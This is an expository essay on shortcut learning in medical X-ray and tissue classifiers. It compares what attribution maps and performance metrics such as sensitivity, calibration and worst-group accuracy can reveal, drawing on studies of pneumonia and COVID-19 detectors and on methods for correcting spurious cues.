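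A metric also covers only the groups someone thought to define. At Mount Sinai Hospital, which supplied some of the training data, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark inverted. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could serve as a cue. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand, and before that nobody would have thought to compute accuracy separately for each make of machine.

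A faulty model can also score well on performance metrics. Delzer and Bender trained a network to find cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. It correctly classified 99.0% of validation images, where the colour nearly always matched the diagnosis, but only 55.3% of test images, where it did not. When Vangala and colleagues removed leaked scans from the brain-tumour collections they audited, scores hardly changed, so a stable score could not rule out leakage.

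The usual answer to this problem is external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place, device or time not represented in its training data. However, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, argue that this may not be enough, because some shortcuts also work on data from other hospitals. If so, a model could pass every available test by relying on shortcuts, and only examining how it makes its predictions would reveal this.

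A check can also reveal a fault before the model is used on any patient. External validation on stored images can do the same, so this is an advantage only where no such images exist.

### What the metrics count

Sensitivity and specificity count the two kinds of error separately:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{ill patients flagged}}{\text{all ill patients}},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{\text{healthy patients not flagged}}{\text{all healthy patients}}.$$

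A model usually returns a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The right choice depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to alarm a healthy person, which is a fact about medicine, not the model. The AUC doesn't reflect this choice because it measures only how well the model ranks patients.

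A well-calibrated model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of pneumonia have it. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if every probability it gives is half what it should be. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration. For an ill patient, the squared difference is 0.01 if the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 0.64 if it gave 0.2.

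Worst-group accuracy requires a list of groups, such as ill patients with and without a tag. External validation is a choice of test data, so a developer can compute any of these metrics on that data.

### A hospital tag at two hospitals

Suppose a chest X-ray model relies partly on a tag that its home hospital prints on most images from the ward for lung disease. A second hospital prints no such tag. Each hospital runs the model on 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill. The model's sensitivity is 90% at home and 55% at the second hospital. Its specificity rises from 90% to 95%, because no healthy patient at the second hospital has a tag that could trigger a false alarm. (All these figures are invented.)

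| | Home hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 55 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 45 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 50% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 91% |

At the second hospital, the model misses 45 ill patients instead of 10, yet its overall accuracy is a percentage point higher and its flags are more likely to be right. Someone who watched only those two figures would conclude that the model had improved. If missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 290 at the original hospital (10 × 20 + 90) and 945 at the second (45 × 20 + 45). The reported metric therefore has to reflect what the hospital cares about.

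In this example, an attribution map could have shown only that the tag influences the model. It would have been valuable to learn this at the first hospital, before the second one bought the model. But the map could not have provided any of the numbers in the table.

To see why, compare two models that both find 90 of the 100 ill patients at home, where 80 of them have the tag.

| | Model A | Model B |
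|---|---|---|
| Found at home, with tag (of 80) | 79 | 74 |
| Found at home, without tag (of 20) | 11 | 16 |
| Sensitivity without tag | 55% | 80% |
| Missed at a hospital without tags (of 100) | 45 | 20 |

The maps of both models might highlight the tag. Model A's might be brighter there, but no rule converts brightness into a number of missed patients. Model A would probably also have the higher spurious score, but that isn't enough either, because the number of missed patients depends on the model's sensitivity when the tag is absent.

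Attribution maps also have no standard for acceptance. A hospital can decide in advance to reject any model with a sensitivity below 85%, but nobody knows what share of the attribution on a tag would be too much. The trials with planted cues showed that a map can even highlight a tag that the model ignores.

The map can help a developer identify a group of images to test separately. Once the developer suspects the tag, the home hospital's test images are enough for a first forecast. Model A found 11 of the 20 ill patients without a tag, so the developer should expect a sensitivity of about 55% where there are no tags. With only 20 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 77%, or between 23 and 68 missed patients out of every 100 ill patients. The forecast also assumes that the second hospital's patients and machines are otherwise similar. It is still far more useful than the map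 alone, though without the map the developer might never have split the images by tag.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence on real X-rays. They trained models on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai, and from both, then tested each model on new images from the same source and on images from Indiana.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at Indiana |
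|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had the largest drop in AUC at Indiana, but it also had the highest AUC there. When the researchers tested it on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Most of its advantage on the combined internal test therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart, and it ranked Indiana's patients about as well as those of either training hospital. A large drop from internal to external AUC can occur because a cue inflated the internal score, even if the model is no worse at the new hospital.

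The researchers' controlled experiment is more informative about whether the cue also did harm, because the training sets were all the same size and had the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
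| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All four unbalanced models did better than the balanced one on data from the training hospitals and worse on data from Indiana. The Indiana confidence intervals are about ±0.09 and overlap, so how much worse they did there is uncertain. But the pattern is what one would expect if the models had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

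The metrics closest to clinical use look much worse than the AUC. For each test set, the researchers chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of at least 95%, as a screening programme might. The model trained on both hospitals then had a specificity of 70.6% on X-rays from those hospitals and 23.0% at Indiana. There, despite an AUC of 0.815, it found 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 other X-rays, so only 1.3% of the flagged X-rays showed pneumonia. The Indiana specificity is sensitive to a single case, though, because with only 39 cases the threshold depends on the one with the second-lowest score.

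The models were also poorly calibrated. On a plot of actual against predicted pneumonia rates, the ideal slope is 1. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for the model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, to 10.4 for the reverse. A doctor who relied on the predicted probabilities would have greatly overestimated the risk at NIH and underestimated it at Mount Sinai.

The maps contributed less than people often suppose, partly because they explain a different network, one trained to identify the hospital. On 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in the map were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially influential, and in some images the network had detected the metal token that technicians place there to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not remove the cue, because so many other cells also identify the hospital. But the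 maps don't show that the pneumonia model used the token. The evidence that the pneumonia model relied on the hospital came from the AUCs and from the experiment with pneumonia rates.

### COVID-19 radiographs

DeGrave and colleagues copied how other researchers had built COVID-19 detectors early in the pandemic. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negatives came from NIH. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. They used X-rays from Spain's Valencia region for external validation.

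The researchers report that the models lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on Spanish images also did well on that dataset and badly on the other, even though their positive and negative images came from one region. Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely cause.

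Attribution maps helped explain the drop. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows from published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed how opaque the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but it often also added or removed markers.

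They confirmed two of these suspicions by editing images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they appeared more often in positive X-rays, also raised the odds. The external test had measured how much performance the models lost, and the maps and edits identified some of the causes. A developer needs both, since the size of the loss doesn't indicate what to change in the data.

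The argument that external validation can miss shortcuts is based on the same study. The difference in patients' positions existed in both datasets, so a model that relied on it could keep some of its performance on the Spanish data. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

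The arithmetic supports their claim if any of the surviving half depended on shortcuts, but they did not measure how much of it did. Their evidence for position is the edited images. For sex and beam direction, they showed only that a network can detect these attributes, which is weaker evidence.

Shortcuts that work across hospitals are nevertheless the best argument for looking inside a model. Zech and colleagues point out that a pneumonia model could learn to recognise portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. This shortcut would work in most hospitals, so external validation would not expose it, but the model would tell doctors little they didn't already know. The same is true of a model that detects a collapsed lung by recognising the patient's chest drain, because hospitals everywhere insert drains.

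Even here, a metric such as sensitivity among patients without a drain would expose the fault at the first hospital, once someone thought to measure it. DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a "prerequisite" for clinical use, but they require it in addition to external validation.

### What it takes to correct a cue

Delzer and Bender's study shows why a developer who removes a cue can't safely skip performance metrics just because the cue has disappeared from the maps. They used five image collections, including faces, cancer tissue and ovarian follicles, and made two versions of each collection except the follicles, giving nine datasets. In those eight versions, one or two groups that contradicted the cue each made up only 1% of the images, which left eight training images and two validation images per rare group. The follicle dataset had less extreme proportions and a natural cue,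 size, because larger follicles are usually more mature.

They then applied five correction methods to the same nine faulty networks. The table shows each method's results averaged over the nine datasets. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups (each class with and without the cue).

| Method | What someone has to know about the cue | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
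|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR: refit the last layer on a small balanced set | Which images in that set have the cue | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO: give more weight to groups with high error | Which training images have the cue | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC: remove the cue's direction from the features | Which images in a representative sample have it | 75.2% | 47.9% |
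| RR-ClArC: penalise sensitivity to that direction | The same | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD: train on counterfactual images that a teacher relabels | No labels for the cue, but a teacher who knows the true classes | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The four methods that need labels for the cue also needed them for the validation images, to choose the best version of the corrected network. CFKD doesn't need these labels. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, and if the teacher judges that the true class hasn't changed, it adds the altered image to the training set with the original label. The teacher is supposed to be a human expert, but in the experiment it was another network, trained on data in which the cue didn't predict the label. The experiment may therefore somewhat overstate CFKD's lead, since few developers have such data and a tired expert makes more mistakes.

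To test how the methods perform when the cue is unlabelled, Delzer and Bender obtained labels by grouping attribution maps with SpRAy. They got usable labels for all four groups on only five of the nine datasets, mostly by drawing the groups by hand. In one group of 30 smiling-task images that were supposed to have a bold watermark, only 20% did. SpRAy also grouped tissue images by a black bar and faces by background colour. These may have been unplanned cues that the metrics would have missed, but without labels for them, the researchers could not measure accuracy in the resulting groups to find out whether the cues mattered.

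### When a correction lowers accuracy

Some corrections made the classifiers worse. RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. On one version of the tissue images, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactual images and could not find what was wrong with them. The failure was visible only in the accuracy for each group, not in the explanations.

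Removing a cue can also remove something useful. P-ClArC applies the same change to every class, so it may delete a feature that is spurious for one class and legitimate for another. The skin-lesion network's accuracy fell sharply when researchers removed the one prototype that Proto-RSet would not remove. A cue can also have too little influence to justify the risk of removing it, as may be true of the blue strips around the aeroplanes. Deciding between these cases requires measuring accuracy before and after removal.

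However, per-group metrics are only reliable with enough images in each group. With two validation images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on half of such images has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such networks, and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly score 100%. Delzer and Bender saw a similar problem with P-ClArC on one version of the hair-colour task. Validation accuracy was highest when they applied the correction after the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest when they applied it after the sixth. In very small datasets, per-group metrics can be as misleading as attribution maps, though a confidence interval at least shows how uncertain the metrics are.

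### Checks that produce numbers

Some checks produce numbers rather than pictures, such as the spurious score and the count of false positives on Spurious ImageNet's real photographs. These are good metrics for measuring reliance on a known cue. They still measure something different from sensitivity, because the harm from that reliance also depends on how often the cue appears where people use the model.

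*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a numerical check for datasets that uses networks called shortcut detectives, each of which responds to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Unlike most attribution maps, it has a clear threshold, but that threshold only establishes whether a cue is present, and the method covers only the kinds of cue for which someone has built a detective.

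Some recent methods combine prototypes with metrics. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) divide a dataset into two clusters by a network's features and select the 20 images closest to each centre. They then pick out the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster, and a language model describes them for an expert to judge.

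The method can also use the Brier score to choose the suspicious cluster without an expert. If a cluster shares a spurious cue, the network should make confident predictions that are right for the class that usually has the cue and wrong for the other. Suppose a cluster of tagged X-rays has 90 ill patients and 10 healthy ones, and the model gives all of them a 95% probability of illness. The Brier score is 0.0025 for the ill patients and 0.9025 for the healthy ones. The prototypes suggest what the cue is, and the scores show that the network makes errors when the cue points to the wrong class. Kuhn and colleagues still want people involved, because suppressing features blindly can reduce performance.

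### What an audit has to establish

Guidelines for predictive models in medicine have traditionally required developers to list every feature and report its coefficient. Zech and colleagues consider this impossible for deep learning. Their network had 6,963,081 weights, and they describe heatmaps as an inexact way to identify what drives its predictions. They ask instead for prospective tests on new patients at a variety of hospitals, and an assessment of how the model affects diagnostic accuracy. This seems the right priority, because an explanation can't make up for a sensitivity of 55%, and a model with high sensitivity in every relevant group may be worth using even if nobody can fully explain it.

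An auditor who wants to know whether a model is safe to use has several questions to settle, and they need different evidence.

| Question | What can answer it | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cue common in one class and rare in others? | Counts in random samples from each class | A single attribution map, overall accuracy |
| Does the model use the cue? | Adding and removing the cue, with a control edit | Prototypes chosen from the data alone |
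| Are there cues that nobody has thought of? | Grouped maps, part prototypes and generated images can suggest some, but can't rule out others | Metrics for groups defined in advance |
| How many ill patients will the model miss here? | Sensitivity on labelled local patients, at the threshold in use | Maps, prototypes, the spurious score, AUC |
| How many healthy patients will it alarm? | Specificity on the same patients, at the same threshold | Maps, prototypes, AUC |
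| Can doctors take its probabilities at face value? | Calibration on local patients | Maps, AUC |
| Which patients does it serve worst? | Accuracy in each group, once someone has defined the groups | Overall accuracy |
| Will it work at another hospital? | External validation at that hospital | An internal test, a map that looks right |
| Would it still work if medical practice changed? | Tests on patients without the suspected cue | External validation at hospitals with the same practice |
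| Did a correction help? | Accuracy in each group before and after, on images that played no part in choosing the correction | A map from which the cue has disappeared |
| Is the model good enough to use? | Comparison with a standard that people who know the cost of errors set in advance | Any map, or any metric without such a standard |
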